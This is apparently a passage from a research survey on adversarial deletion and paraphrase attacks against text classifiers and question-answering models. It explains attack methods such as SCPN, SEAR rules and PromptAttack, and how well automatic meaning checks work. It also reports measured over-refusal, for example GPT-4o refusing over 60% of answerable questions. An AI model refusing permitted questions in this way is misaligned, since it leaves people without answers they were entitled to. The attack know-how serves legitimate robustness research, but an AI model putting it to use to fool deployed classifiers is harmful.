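Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, include a control that the MovieQA experiment lacked. For each question, they separately delete a sentence that annotators marked as supporting the answer and a non-supporting sentence from the same paragraph with exactly the same number of tokens. They test open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on questions that require facts from several places. In the data they used to develop the test, neither deletion changed the answer in 63–78% of pairs.

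The two rates measure different things, although this result looks like the reverse of the MovieQA one. The 63–78% includes answers that were wrong both before and after the deletion. An annotated sentence may also be only one of several that lead to the answer, and Lei and Liu note that the annotations mark sentences that support the answer, whether or not they are necessary.

In a second test, the researchers removed words from passages that a compression program had already shortened. Removing supporting words still lowered F1 by 25 to 34 points more on average than removing the same number of other words.

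For a stricter test of whether answers stay the same, they used MuSiQue's answerable and unanswerable sets of paragraphs. Models gave the same answer from the unanswerable paragraphs for 18.3–22.4% of the questions they had answered correctly from the answerable ones.

Memory seems to explain only a few of the answers that stayed the same after the deletion. Lei and Liu found 751 pairs in which the answer did not change even though the deletion had removed the only mention of the answer or of a name needed to reach it. When they gave the models these questions without the documents, the models answered only 87 (12%) correctly. In the other cases, the remaining text may have helped, perhaps by leaving only one plausible name, but Lei and Liu only partly analysed the causes.

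Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found a similar pattern without deleting anything. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether documents contained enough information to answer each question, and its judgements were 93% accurate on 115 hand-labelled examples. When the documents were insufficient, leading models of the time still answered 35–62% of questions correctly. Many of these correct answers remained after the researchers excluded questions the models could answer without documents.

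Some correct answers can't come from memory. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on questions whose answers come from web pages published after the model's training data ends. The model still answered 19.8% of the questions correctly without any documents, presumably by guessing or inference. Counting every unsupported correct answer as memorised would therefore overstate memorisation.

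Deleting the evidence sentence can change a model's output scores even when its answer stays the same. For pairs with unchanged answers, Lei and Liu checked whether deleting the evidence or deleting filler lowered the probability of the original answer more, which is close to comparing leave-one-out scores. The evidence deletion lowered it more in only 53.9% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Comparing how each deletion changed the pattern of scores over every possible first token of the answer, including very unlikely ones, identified the evidence deletion in 82.7% of pairs. A leave-one-out score can therefore rank an evidence sentence no higher than filler even when deleting it changes the model's scores for other tokens.

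Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained simple classifiers on models' internal representations to recognise questions that a passage couldn't answer. They trained the classifiers on either SQuAD 2.0 or MuSiQue and tested them on the other dataset. The classifiers ranked an unanswerable question above an answerable one with a probability of 0.77 to 0.90, where chance is 0.5. The models themselves often answered the unanswerable questions anyway.

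### How often models decline

Models decline most reliably when the supporting text is absent and the prompt tells them to abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test with 100 questions and no documents. Without an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo answered every question. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, and GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62.

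*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) instructed a model to answer only from the context and gave it true but off-topic passages. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no context and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% correctly. A model can therefore score low after deletion because it is following the prompt, even if it could answer without the passage.

Models find it harder to decline to answer when the remaining text is still on the subject. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the question "When was the director of *Parasite* born?" as an example. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth. Without the second passage, the context still looks relevant but no longer contains the answer.

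The researchers told twelve open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, then tested each on 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. The models still answered 40.0–99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Phi-4 had the lowest rate, but it also refused 18.3% of the questions with sufficient evidence. Qwen3-32B answered 48.7% of the questions with insufficient evidence and refused 11.7% of those with sufficient evidence. The researchers created only some of the insufficient cases by deletion. In others, they replaced a passage or used a question that couldn't be answered from the passage.

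Chen and colleagues also warn that deletion shortens the context, which can reveal that evidence is missing. In one of their datasets, counting the passages was enough to pick the sufficient context in 89.1% of pairs. A model that declined to answer whenever its context was short would do well on such a test without checking the evidence. Replacing the needed passage with a related one that lacks the answer keeps the length the same, but the replacement usually contains fewer of the question's important words, which can also reveal that evidence is missing.

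A model may also decline often because it is cautious in general. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started from questions that leading models answered correctly and introduced defects such as missing information, ambiguity and contradiction. A correct refusal had to name the right kind of defect. The best scores were 73.0% with single documents and 47.4% with several documents. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on single documents, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

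Some newer models are better at declining unanswerable questions while still attempting answerable ones. In *DeclineCraft*, Gemini 3 Flash declined only 3.7% of unanswerable questions without documents. With documents from one search, it declined 71.3% and still attempted 95.1% of the answerable questions. The absence of an answer in the documents seems to have served as a cue to decline.

Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, come closest to deleting one important sentence. They used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. From each puzzle, they removed the example whose loss affected the most questions. In 46 of the puzzles, this was the only example containing a word that some question required. They also made a version of each puzzle with a random example removed. The prompt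 told the models to use only the given context and to write "N/A" if they couldn't answer.

| Model | Score, original puzzles | Score, key example removed | Edited puzzles declined (of 106) | Declined only after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.406 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.662 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.293 | 30 | 21 |

Each score is the average share of answers that were exactly correct, counting declined puzzles as zero. Claude declined more often after the edits, but almost equally often whether the missing example was the key one (11 puzzles) or a random one (10). On 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well after an edit that it had judged would make the puzzle unsolvable. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.7 to 0.9.

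These results are weaker evidence of unsupported answering than they look. Most questions in an edited puzzle were still answerable, so average scores should change little. The abstention counts are for whole puzzles, so they may miss a model that declined only the damaged question. A good solver could also reconstruct a missing word if it shares its stem with words in other examples. The puzzles are public, so models may have memorised some answers. Each model attempted each version only once, so chance may explain part of the rise on the Cherokee puzzle.

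*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) replaces the correct option in multiple-choice science questions with a wrong one, instead of deleting the evidence. It tested eight models, including ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Abstention rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant only for those two models. ChatGPT Astra already abstained on 63.0% of the questions when the correct option was present, so its abstention rate without that option, taken alone, would have looked like good detection of missing answers.

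### When the remaining text suggests another answer

After a deletion, the text may still contain a plausible wrong answer, such as Gondor in the plot about Sam's wedding. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes earlier work in which telling small language models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models, from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families, on passages containing a planted false answer. Excluding cases in which the models declined to answer, 59.6% of their 2,350 answers repeated the planted name, 36.2% were other wrong answers, and only 4.3% were correct answers from memory. These rates can't be applied directly to plain deletion, where no one plants a false answer and the text only mentions a wrong one, like Gondor.

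## Deleting important sentences in text classification

A MovieQA question usually depends on one sentence of the plot, but a film review tends to support its label in many places. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects datasets in which people marked the text that justifies each label. Annotators who marked all the supporting text in 50 film reviews found about 12 passages per review, making up 19% of the words. Deleting one sentence leaves most of these passages in place, so a careful reader would normally give the same label, and a classifier that then changes its label is oversensitive.

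Fact-checking is closer to reading comprehension, because the classifier gets a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that 87% of the claims in FEVER, a large dataset based on Wikipedia, have only one sentence of evidence. Without that sentence, the correct label usually becomes "not enough information", and a classifier that keeps its original label may be overstable.

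Annotations can miss passages that support the label, because annotators often stop once they have marked enough to justify it. In a dataset of questions about medical trials, the original annotators marked about 1.3 passages per question. When DeYoung and colleagues had medical professionals mark everything relevant for some of the questions, they found about five per question. A tester who deletes only the originally marked passage could therefore leave about four other relevant passages in the text.

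Repeated evidence for a label protects a classifier against sentence deletion only if the classifier uses that evidence. The classifier may depend on one or two words even when a reader can find a dozen reasons for the label.

### Early attacks on words

In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) tried to fool text classifiers by inserting text, modifying words (mostly by misspelling them) and removing words. One of the classifiers sorted short encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, such as Film, Building and Company. They found the most important phrases by using gradients or by blanking out one word at a time. To preserve the meaning, they removed only inessential words, such as some adjectives.

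One entry describes *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, a British television series. Removing "British" lowered the classifier's confidence in Film from 95.5% to 60.5%. Nationality is irrelevant to whether the entry belongs in that class, so the classifier was relying on the wrong word. But it still chose Film, and the rest of the entry mentioned the television series, its broadcast and its actors.

Another entry, about three historic roads in Boston, shows why Liang and colleagues combined their edits. The classifier labelled it Building with 83.7% confidence, and each edit alone left that label in place:

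- Removing "historic" lowered the confidence by 27.3 points.
- Inserting an invented sentence about an exhibition of Navy aircraft lowered it by 17.5 points.
- Replacing a letter in "Castle" with a similar-looking character lowered it by 10.1 points.

All three edits together changed the label to Means of Transportation, with 95.7% confidence. Separately, the edits lowered the confidence in Building by a total of 54.9 points, which would have left it at 28.8%. It fell to 4.3% or less, so the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects.

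Liang and colleagues list 26 successful attacks on this classifier. Fifteen included a removal, but only one used removal alone. These counts don't give a success rate for removal, because they chose the edits by hand and each attack had to reach a particular wrong class. They also give an exception from a classifier that labels text objective or subjective. Removing one phrase from a list of policy aims changed the label from objective to subjective, although the other aims on the list were similar.

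Twenty-three students classified the original texts with 94.2% accuracy and the edited texts with 94.8%. The edits therefore seem to have preserved most labels, though the test didn't separate removals from the other edits.

In *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, Samanta and Mehta (2017) automated a similar attack. They ranked words by their effect on the classifier and edited them in that order until the label changed. They deleted a word only if it was a high-scoring adverb. Otherwise, they inserted an adverb before an adjective or replaced the word, using synonyms, typos that are also real words, and keywords specific to the film's genre.

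Samanta and Mehta's attack reduced accuracy from 74.53% to 32.55% on IMDB film reviews and from 63.43% to 50.10% on tweets labelled by the author's gender. They don't report how much of this came from deletion. Replacement words clearly mattered, since accuracy on the film reviews fell only to 57.31% without the genre keywords. They measured similarity of meaning with software and don't report asking readers whether the labels still fit the edited texts. In one positive review, "a real winner" became "a real whiner", and deleting "interesting" left "an 2 hours". They suggest that a better attack would modify whole sentences.

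A later experiment comes closer to testing deletion alone, though it deletes words rather than sentences. Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, made 100 copies of each of 990 IMDB reviews and deleted ten random words from each copy. The deletions fooled the classifier in 12,873 of the 99,000 copies, or 13%. Because each review appears 100 times, a few reviews close to the border between positive and negative could account for many of these cases.

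Samadi and Sullivan then trained a second network to predict which deletions would work. They replaced selected nouns, verbs and adjectives with a placeholder, and accuracy fell from 97% to between 54% and 73%. It fell most with the smallest edits, which replaced 1% of the words. However, they tested only the 100 edited reviews, out of 10,000 candidates, that the second network rated most likely to succeed. The result shows that the classification of some reviews depends heavily on a few words, but not how much accuracy would fall on typical reviews.

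### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers also delete text to test explanations of a model's output. In this work, an explanation is a rationale, meaning a part of the input that supposedly led to the output. DeYoung and colleagues use two scores to test whether it really did. If *p*(*x*) is again the model's probability for its original output and *r* is the rationale, then

comprehensiveness(*r*) = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

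sufficiency(*r*) = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone).

High comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed. Sufficiency is scored in the opposite direction, so a low value means that the model is about as confident with the rationale alone as with the full text. When the rationale is one sentence, its comprehensiveness is the leave-one-out score.

The invented review with two complaints about the acting shows why both scores are useful. One of the complaints has a comprehensiveness of only 0.003, but its sufficiency is −0.008 because the classifier is slightly more confident when it sees that complaint alone. That complaint is therefore enough for the label, but it isn't the only support for it, since the two complaints together have a comprehensiveness of 0.716.

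A large fall in the model's confidence after deletion shows that the rationale contains text the model depended on, which is a good result for someone testing an explanation. The fall also brings an attacker closer to a different label, but an attack needs the label to change, and comprehensiveness doesn't measure that. With two labels, a fall from 0.97 to 0.60 gives a high score of 0.37 without changing the label, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 scores only 0.10 and changes it. A large fall isn't necessarily a fault in the model either, since a fact-checking model should become less confident when it loses the evidence.

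DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME as ways of ranking words, with random rankings as a control. They deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the resulting drops in probability.

| Dataset | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |
| FEVER (claims) | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 |
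| MultiRC (questions on passages) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 |

On FEVER, deleting the words with the most attention had hardly more effect than deleting random words, but LIME found words that the model depended on. The low scores in the last two rows are weak evidence about those tasks, because the texts were too long for the BERT-based model and the simpler models that DeYoung and colleagues used instead performed poorly, with F1 scores of 0.471 and 0.429. If a model has barely learned a task, it may have little justified confidence for deletions to reduce.

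LIME's score on film reviews is close to its scores on FEVER and MultiRC, even though a review contains much more support. This may be because the tests delete up to half of the words from anywhere in the text, so they can remove repeated support all at once. People marked the evidence in most of these datasets by the sentence, but the scores don't measure the effect of deleting a single sentence. As with other deletion scores, part of the drop may also occur because the damaged text reads oddly.

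On film reviews, attention agreed with the human markings better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality), but deleting the text LIME selected lowered the model's confidence more. An attacker who deletes the sentence a person finds most persuasive may therefore miss the one the classifier depends on.

### Ten sentences from a lesson

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) deleted whole sentences from much longer texts, transcripts of 15-minute segments of American elementary mathematics lessons. Expert observers had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in each segment from 1 to 7. The researchers trained several models, including ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT), to predict this rating and tested them on 1,230 segments.

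For these trained models, they ranked sentences with SHAP, which estimates each sentence's average contribution to the score across different combinations of the other sentences. They also asked larger language models to rate the segments and name the ten sentences that had most influenced the rating. They then deleted the top ten sentences one by one and rescored the segment with the same model after each deletion.

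The table shows how far the average score fell; negative numbers mean it rose. The last column is the reported average effect of one random deletion, multiplied by ten. Bueno and colleagues matched the random sentences to the ranked ones for length.

| Model | Top sentence deleted | Top ten deleted | Ten random sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base | 0.051 | 0.219 | 0.075 |
| BERT large | 0.080 | 0.329 | 0.082 |
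| DeBERTaV3 large | 0.009 | 0.049 | −0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.017 | 0.174 | −0.076 |
| Mistral Small | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.031 | 0.388 | −0.036 |

For ALBERT base, ranked deletions lowered the score about three times as much as random ones, so the highly ranked sentences did affect the model. The effect was small on a seven-point scale, however. The first deletion lowered the score by 0.051 and the tenth by only 0.009 more, as one would expect if many sentences each contributed a little.

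ALBERT base gave nearly all segments similar scores, with an average of 4.10 and a standard deviation of 0.28. A fall of 0.219 is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the change was larger for this model than it looks on the scale alone. If the scores were normally distributed and every one fell by 0.219, about 13% would round to a different whole number.

The averages also understate the effect, because deleting poor feedback can raise the score and deleting good feedback can lower it, and these changes cancel out. An attacker who only wanted to lower the score would delete only the sentences that raise it, and might lower it more than the table shows.

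The models also predicted the expert's ratings poorly. ALBERT base was off by 0.98 points on average, while giving every segment the same middling score would have been off by 0.96. Its scores may therefore have changed little after deletion because it makes little use of the transcript, as well as because the remaining sentences repeat the deleted evidence. Bueno and colleagues had no human markings of the important sentences, and no expert rated the edited transcripts, so the experiment does not show whether the models' scores should have changed.

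The larger language models were less predictable. For Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the sentence it ranked first raised the average score slightly. Qwen3 235B had the largest total fall, but more than a third of it came with the tenth deletion. On average, SHAP also picked only one or two of the ten sentences these models named. Asking a language model which sentences mattered to its rating is therefore a weak way to choose what to delete.

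SHAP's choices partly carried over to other models. When Bueno and colleagues deleted the sentence that SHAP ranked first for one of the trained models, the language models' scores often shifted immediately, then changed little with further deletions. An attacker could therefore use a small model to choose which sentences to delete when attacking a larger one whose internals are hidden, though the larger model's score might not change much.

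### Claims that lose their evidence

In fact-checking, deleting even a few words can remove the basis for a verdict. One FEVER claim dates the discovery of uranium-235 to 2005. The evidence against it is a sentence stating that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered it in 1935. Without the words "in 1935", that sentence is still grammatical but no longer refutes the claim.

Atanasova and colleagues removed whole sentences or optional phrases, such as dates, adjectives and adverbs, from the evidence in three fact-checking datasets. They asked annotators whether the remaining evidence was enough to check the claim. The annotators' answers separate harmless deletions from ones that should change the verdict, which a fall in probability can't do.

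BERT and two related models were best at noticing missing evidence when the deletion removed part of a date, with 63% accuracy, and worst when it removed an adverb or adverbial phrase, with 21%. They often treated the shortened evidence as sufficient when people did not. An attacker could exploit this by deleting a qualification from the evidence, and would not need to change the model's verdict.

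Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, extended the test to large language models that cite the sentences behind their verdicts. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The model reads a claim and a set of sentences, gives a verdict and cites its evidence.
2. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask the model to check the claim again.
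3. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, each time deleting whatever the model has just cited.

Once the evidence is gone, a model that follows the evidence should answer "not enough information". Deng and colleagues keep the original verdict as the answer key, so accuracy should fall. If *a*₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and *a*₁ the accuracy after the first round, they define

immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁ / *a*₀.

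For example, if a model is right on 80% of claims at first and still gives the original verdict on 40% of claims after one round, its immediate sensitivity is 0.5. A model that checked evidence perfectly would score 1 if each first deletion removed all the support. A second measure applies the same formula to the final round.

The models did not reach that ideal. Their accuracy fell at first but then levelled off above zero, so they kept some verdicts through every round of deletion. In one case, Llama 3 8B judged the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London to be supported, and cited the sentence that said so. After the researchers deleted that sentence, the model kept its verdict and cited another that didn't support the claim.

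Deng and colleagues attribute the surviving verdicts mainly to facts the models learned in training. That is plausible for a famous band, but their evidence from inside the model is indirect. They compared the neurons that were most active when a model checked claims against evidence with those most active when it relied on memory. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%, and each contained neurons the other lacked. This suggests that the two ways of checking differ somewhat inside the model, but it doesn't show which one produced a particular verdict.

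There are other possible explanations. Atanasova and colleagues describe earlier work in which models trained on FEVER could judge claims from their wording alone. A model might also cite the wrong sentence, in which case the first deletion leaves the real evidence in place. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that low immediate sensitivity can mean either poor citation or little reliance on the cited text. As with multiple-choice questions, testing the model without evidence would show how many verdicts don't depend on it.

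A further complication is that documents can contain evidence that nobody marked, even in FEVER. When Deng and colleagues built training examples by deleting evidence, they worried that another sentence in the same document might still justify the original verdict. They had three language models search each document for more evidence, and added the sentences that a majority selected to the evidence already marked. This makes "not enough information" more likely to be the correct label after the deletion, though any evidence that most of the models did not select would remain.

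## Writing paraphrases and checking that they keep the meaning

A paraphrase attack needs a set of candidate rewordings of a sentence to choose from. Researchers have produced candidates by translating the sentence into another language and back, training a network to rewrite it in a given grammatical form, applying replacement rules, and prompting a language model. All of these methods sometimes change the meaning, so most attacks include automatic checks on the candidates. In careful studies, people also judge whether the original labels still fit the edited texts.

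### Translating a sentence out and back

In back-translation, a program translates an English sentence into another language and then back into English. Translation programs rank many possible outputs by probability, so one sentence can yield several candidate paraphrases.

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, back-translated each sentence with a Czech–English system and kept the ten most probable outputs. They attacked two LSTM classifiers. One labelled sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) positive or negative, and the other judged whether one short sentence follows from another (the SICK dataset). An item counted as broken if the classifier was right on the original and wrong on at least one of the ten rewordings. Back-translation broke 20.2% of the SST items and 20.4% of the SICK items.

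Back-translation mostly swaps words and keeps the sentence structure. In one review, "ruthlessness" became "recklessness" and "frailty" became "weakness", while the rest of the sentence was nearly unchanged.

The same programs can also score a candidate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, translated sentences through Portuguese and French. They write *P*(*x*′|*x*) for the probability that the round trip turns *x* into *x*′, and define

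*S*(*x*, *x*′) = min(1, *P*(*x*′|*x*) / *P*(*x*|*x*)).

They divide by *P*(*x*|*x*), the probability of getting the original sentence back, because when a sentence has many good paraphrases, each gets only a small share of the probability. Without the division, those paraphrases would score lower than the paraphrase of a sentence that has only one. They set the minimum score at 0.0008, which best separated the sentence pairs that crowd workers judged equivalent from the rest. A paraphrase can therefore be 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence and still pass.

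They tested this on a sentiment classifier and on a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images, using 100 correctly handled items for each. For each item, they took the highest-scoring paraphrase that changed the output and asked at least ten people how close its meaning was to the original. The method found a paraphrase that changed the output and that raters accepted in 36% of comparisons for the image questions and 26% for sentiment. When other workers picked the best of the five highest-scoring candidates, the rates rose to 45% and 33%, so the highest-scoring candidate was often not the most faithful. Workers who wrote their own paraphrases, with ten attempts per item, reached 34% and 25%.

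### Rewriting to a given sentence structure

To get larger changes in structure, Iyyer and colleagues trained a syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN). They started from more than 50 million sentence pairs, each made of an English sentence and an English machine translation of its Czech counterpart. They used a parser, a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence, to label both sentences in each pair. During training, the network received one sentence and the structure of the second, and learned to write the second.

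The user gives SCPN a sentence and a template, which contains only the top two levels of the desired parse. For "She drove home", the template is a clause made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full parse, and SCPN then writes a sentence to fit it. Given a template with a prepositional phrase, a comma, a subject and a verb phrase, SCPN turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The sentiment classifier labeled the first correctly and the second incorrectly, although both express the same sentiment.

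Some templates don't suit the sentence. SCPN used a question template to paraphrase "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" as "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" Other paraphrases leave out part of the original. One review called a film "moody, heartbreaking" and praised it for characters who are convincing even when the script is not. The paraphrase dropped both adjectives and the word "even", and the classifier changed its label.

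Iyyer and colleagues automatically removed the worst outputs by requiring a minimum overlap in wording and a minimum similarity score. Crowd workers then rated 100 of the remaining pairs. They rated 18.3% of SCPN's outputs and 17.7% of the back-translations as not paraphrases, and a further 19.3% and 17.3% as ungrammatical paraphrases. Forcing the translation program to produce more varied outputs raised its share of non-paraphrases to 49%.

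They also took 100 of the paraphrases that had fooled a classifier and asked three workers per paraphrase to choose the right label. The last column below gives the share of these paraphrases for which the workers' label matched the original label.

| Method | Dataset | Items broken | Fooling paraphrases that kept the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | SST (sentiment) | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Back-translation | SST (sentiment) | 20.2% | 68.1% |
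| SCPN | SICK (sentence pairs) | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Back-translation | SICK (sentence pairs) | 20.4% | 81.0% |

SCPN fooled the classifier on more items in both datasets, and on SST a larger share of the SCPN paraphrases that fooled it were valid. Each method had ten attempts per item, but SCPN's paraphrases varied more, which gave the classifier more chances to fail.

### Replacement rules that people approve

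Instead of writing a new paraphrase for each sentence, Ribeiro and colleagues looked for simple replacements that fool a model on many inputs. They call them semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs). They find them in four steps:

1. Back-translate every sentence in a validation set and keep the paraphrases that change the model's output.
2. Turn each change into candidate rules. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the rules include "What" → "Which", "What color" → "Which color" and "What" plus any noun → "Which" plus that noun.
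3. Discard rules that keep the meaning in fewer than 90% of cases according to the translation score. "What" → "Which" fails here because it also produces "Which is he doing?"
4. Choose a small set of rules that together fool the model on as many sentences as possible, and show them to a person.

Rules that pass the meaning check can look trivial. On a SQuAD model, doubling the question mark turned 3% of correct answers into wrong ones. When asked "How long is the Rhine?", the model answered 1,230 km, but with a second question mark it answered "more than 1,050,000". Contracting "What is" to "What's" made 2% of correct answers wrong, and so did starting a question with "So what". On the sentiment classifier, replacing "movie" with "film" flipped 2% of correct predictions, and replacing "is" with "was" flipped 4%.

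Twenty-six people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing then reviewed 20 rules for each task. On average, they rejected 11.3 rules for image questions and 2.7 for sentiment. Many of the rejected rules changed or removed a preposition, as in "What are the planes parked?" for "What are the planes parked on?" The rules each person accepted, up to ten of them, flipped an average of 14.2% of correct answers to image questions and 10.9% of correct sentiment labels. Rules the same people had written flipped 3.0% for image questions and 3.3% for sentiment.

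At least 20 of the 26 reviewers accepted changing "is" to "was". "Ray Charles was legendary" differs slightly in meaning from "Ray Charles is legendary", but both are praise, so the edit preserves the label in this task. A question about whether someone is still alive would need a stricter rule.

Approving a rule once takes much less work than reviewing every edited sentence, but it leaves some errors in place, since a rule that works in 90% of cases still damages the other 10%. The edits also stay small. For sentiment, the automatic paraphrases that the rules come from differed from the originals by an average of 9 characters, while paraphrases written by people differed by 43.

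### Asking a language model

Prompting a language model to paraphrase requires no parser or translation system. In PromptAttack, which Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) describe in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, the target model writes the texts meant to fool it. The prompt gives the original text and its correct label, asks for a new sentence that keeps the meaning but "should be classified as" one of the other labels, and tells the model how to edit. The nine editing instructions range from adding typos to "Paraphrase the sentence" and "Change the syntactic structure of the sentence". The prompt can also include five example edits.

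Asking a model to change a text's classification conflicts with asking it to keep the text's meaning. If the model is told that a review is positive and asked for a version that should be classified as negative, the easiest way to comply is to make the review less positive.

An automatic filter has to catch such cases. Xu and colleagues compare each new text with the original using BERTScore, which matches every word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. If the score is too low, they discard the new text and test the model on the original again, which counts as a failed attack. A low success rate can therefore mean that the model handled the paraphrases well or that the filter rejected them. These are the success rates against GPT-3.5:

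| Instruction | SST-2 (sentiment), no examples | SST-2, five examples | Average of six test sets, no examples | Average of six, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 10.4% | 39.2% | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Change the syntax | 17.6% | 48.9% | 11.8% | 17.0% |
| Best of all nine instructions | 56.0% | 75.2% | 42.5% | 48.3% |

The bottom row includes typos, emoticons and meaningless handles such as "@kjdjq2", so it is weak evidence about paraphrase alone. The example edits helped almost only on sentiment. On the other five test sets, the average success rate for paraphrases rose only from 9.4% to 10.1%. The examples may have made GPT-3.5 better at paraphrasing reviews or more likely to shift their sentiment, and BERTScore is poorly suited to distinguishing the two.

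Weaker models sometimes fail to follow the instructions. When the prompt included five examples, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 tended to copy their layout and return two sentences joined by an arrow. The filter removed many of these outputs, and the model's average success rate for all nine instructions together fell from 50.8% to 40.1%.

### What the automatic scores measure

Word-mover distance treats each word as a point in space, with words of related meaning close together. Every word in a text of *n* words carries a weight of 1/*n*. The distance between two texts is the least total movement needed to turn one set of weights into the other:

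distance(*x*, *x*′) = min Σ *T*ᵢⱼ *d*(*i*, *j*),

where *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight moved from word *i* of the first text to word *j* of the second and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between those words. A low distance suggests a close paraphrase. Word order has no effect, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are at distance zero.

Sentence-embedding similarity compares two texts by using an encoder to turn each into a vector, or list of numbers. The encoder is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated for similarity by people, Morris and colleagues cite a correlation with the human ratings of 0.782 for the encoder used in many attacks and 0.865 for a version of BERT trained for the purpose. Both encoders do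 well on average but can still make large errors on individual pairs.

One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first has to accept the second. Paraphrases should entail each other, so one way to check a paraphrase is to run an entailment classifier in both directions. Testing one direction isn't enough. "The Hobbits return to the Shire where Sam marries Rosie Cotton" entails "The Hobbits go home and Sam marries Rosie Cotton", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first because it doesn't mention the Shire.

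This check can fail because entailment classifiers are themselves easy to attack, so a paraphrase that causes an error in the target model may also cause one in the checker. SCPN broke one entailment classifier on a third of the SICK items. In tests by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler, the word-replacement attack by Jin and colleagues, succeeded against others more than 94% of the time, though many of its edits may have changed the meaning.

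Language-model fluency is usually measured by perplexity. If *p*ᵢ is the probability a language model gives to the *i*th word after reading the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

Low perplexity means that the wording is predictable. A perplexity check catches garbled text like "a grates, lanky flick", which TextFooler produced from "a grating, emaciated flick". It doesn't compare the text with the original, so a fluent sentence with a different meaning passes. Ribeiro and colleagues chose their translation score partly because it penalises odd wording as well as changes in meaning, but they found that it favours common words and is too lenient about prepositions.

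*Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared scores like these with human ratings of attacked reviews. People judged separately whether each review paraphrased the original, whether it read naturally, and whether it kept the same sentiment. Sentence-embedding scores generally matched the ratings of meaning, and a score for grammatical acceptability matched the ratings of fluency. BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, did worse. Reviews altered by the HotFlip attack scored high on BLEU even though people considered them poor paraphrases. Changing one word leaves most runs of words intact, whatever the new word means.

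### A negation and a changed number

Average agreement with people doesn't protect against particular edits. Take the sentence "The bridge is safe for 20 cars" and three invented rewordings:

- **Negation:** "The bridge is not safe for 20 cars."
- **Changed number:** "The bridge is safe for 90 cars."
- **True paraphrase:** "Twenty cars can cross the bridge safely."

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example represents each word by a vector of length 1 and each sentence by the average of its word vectors. It assumes that the pairs "20" and "90", "20" and "twenty", and "safe" and "safely" each have a cosine of 0.8, and that all other pairs of different words are unrelated, with a cosine of 0. The distance between two word vectors with cosine *c* is √(2 − 2*c*), which is 1.41 for unrelated words and 0.63 for related ones.

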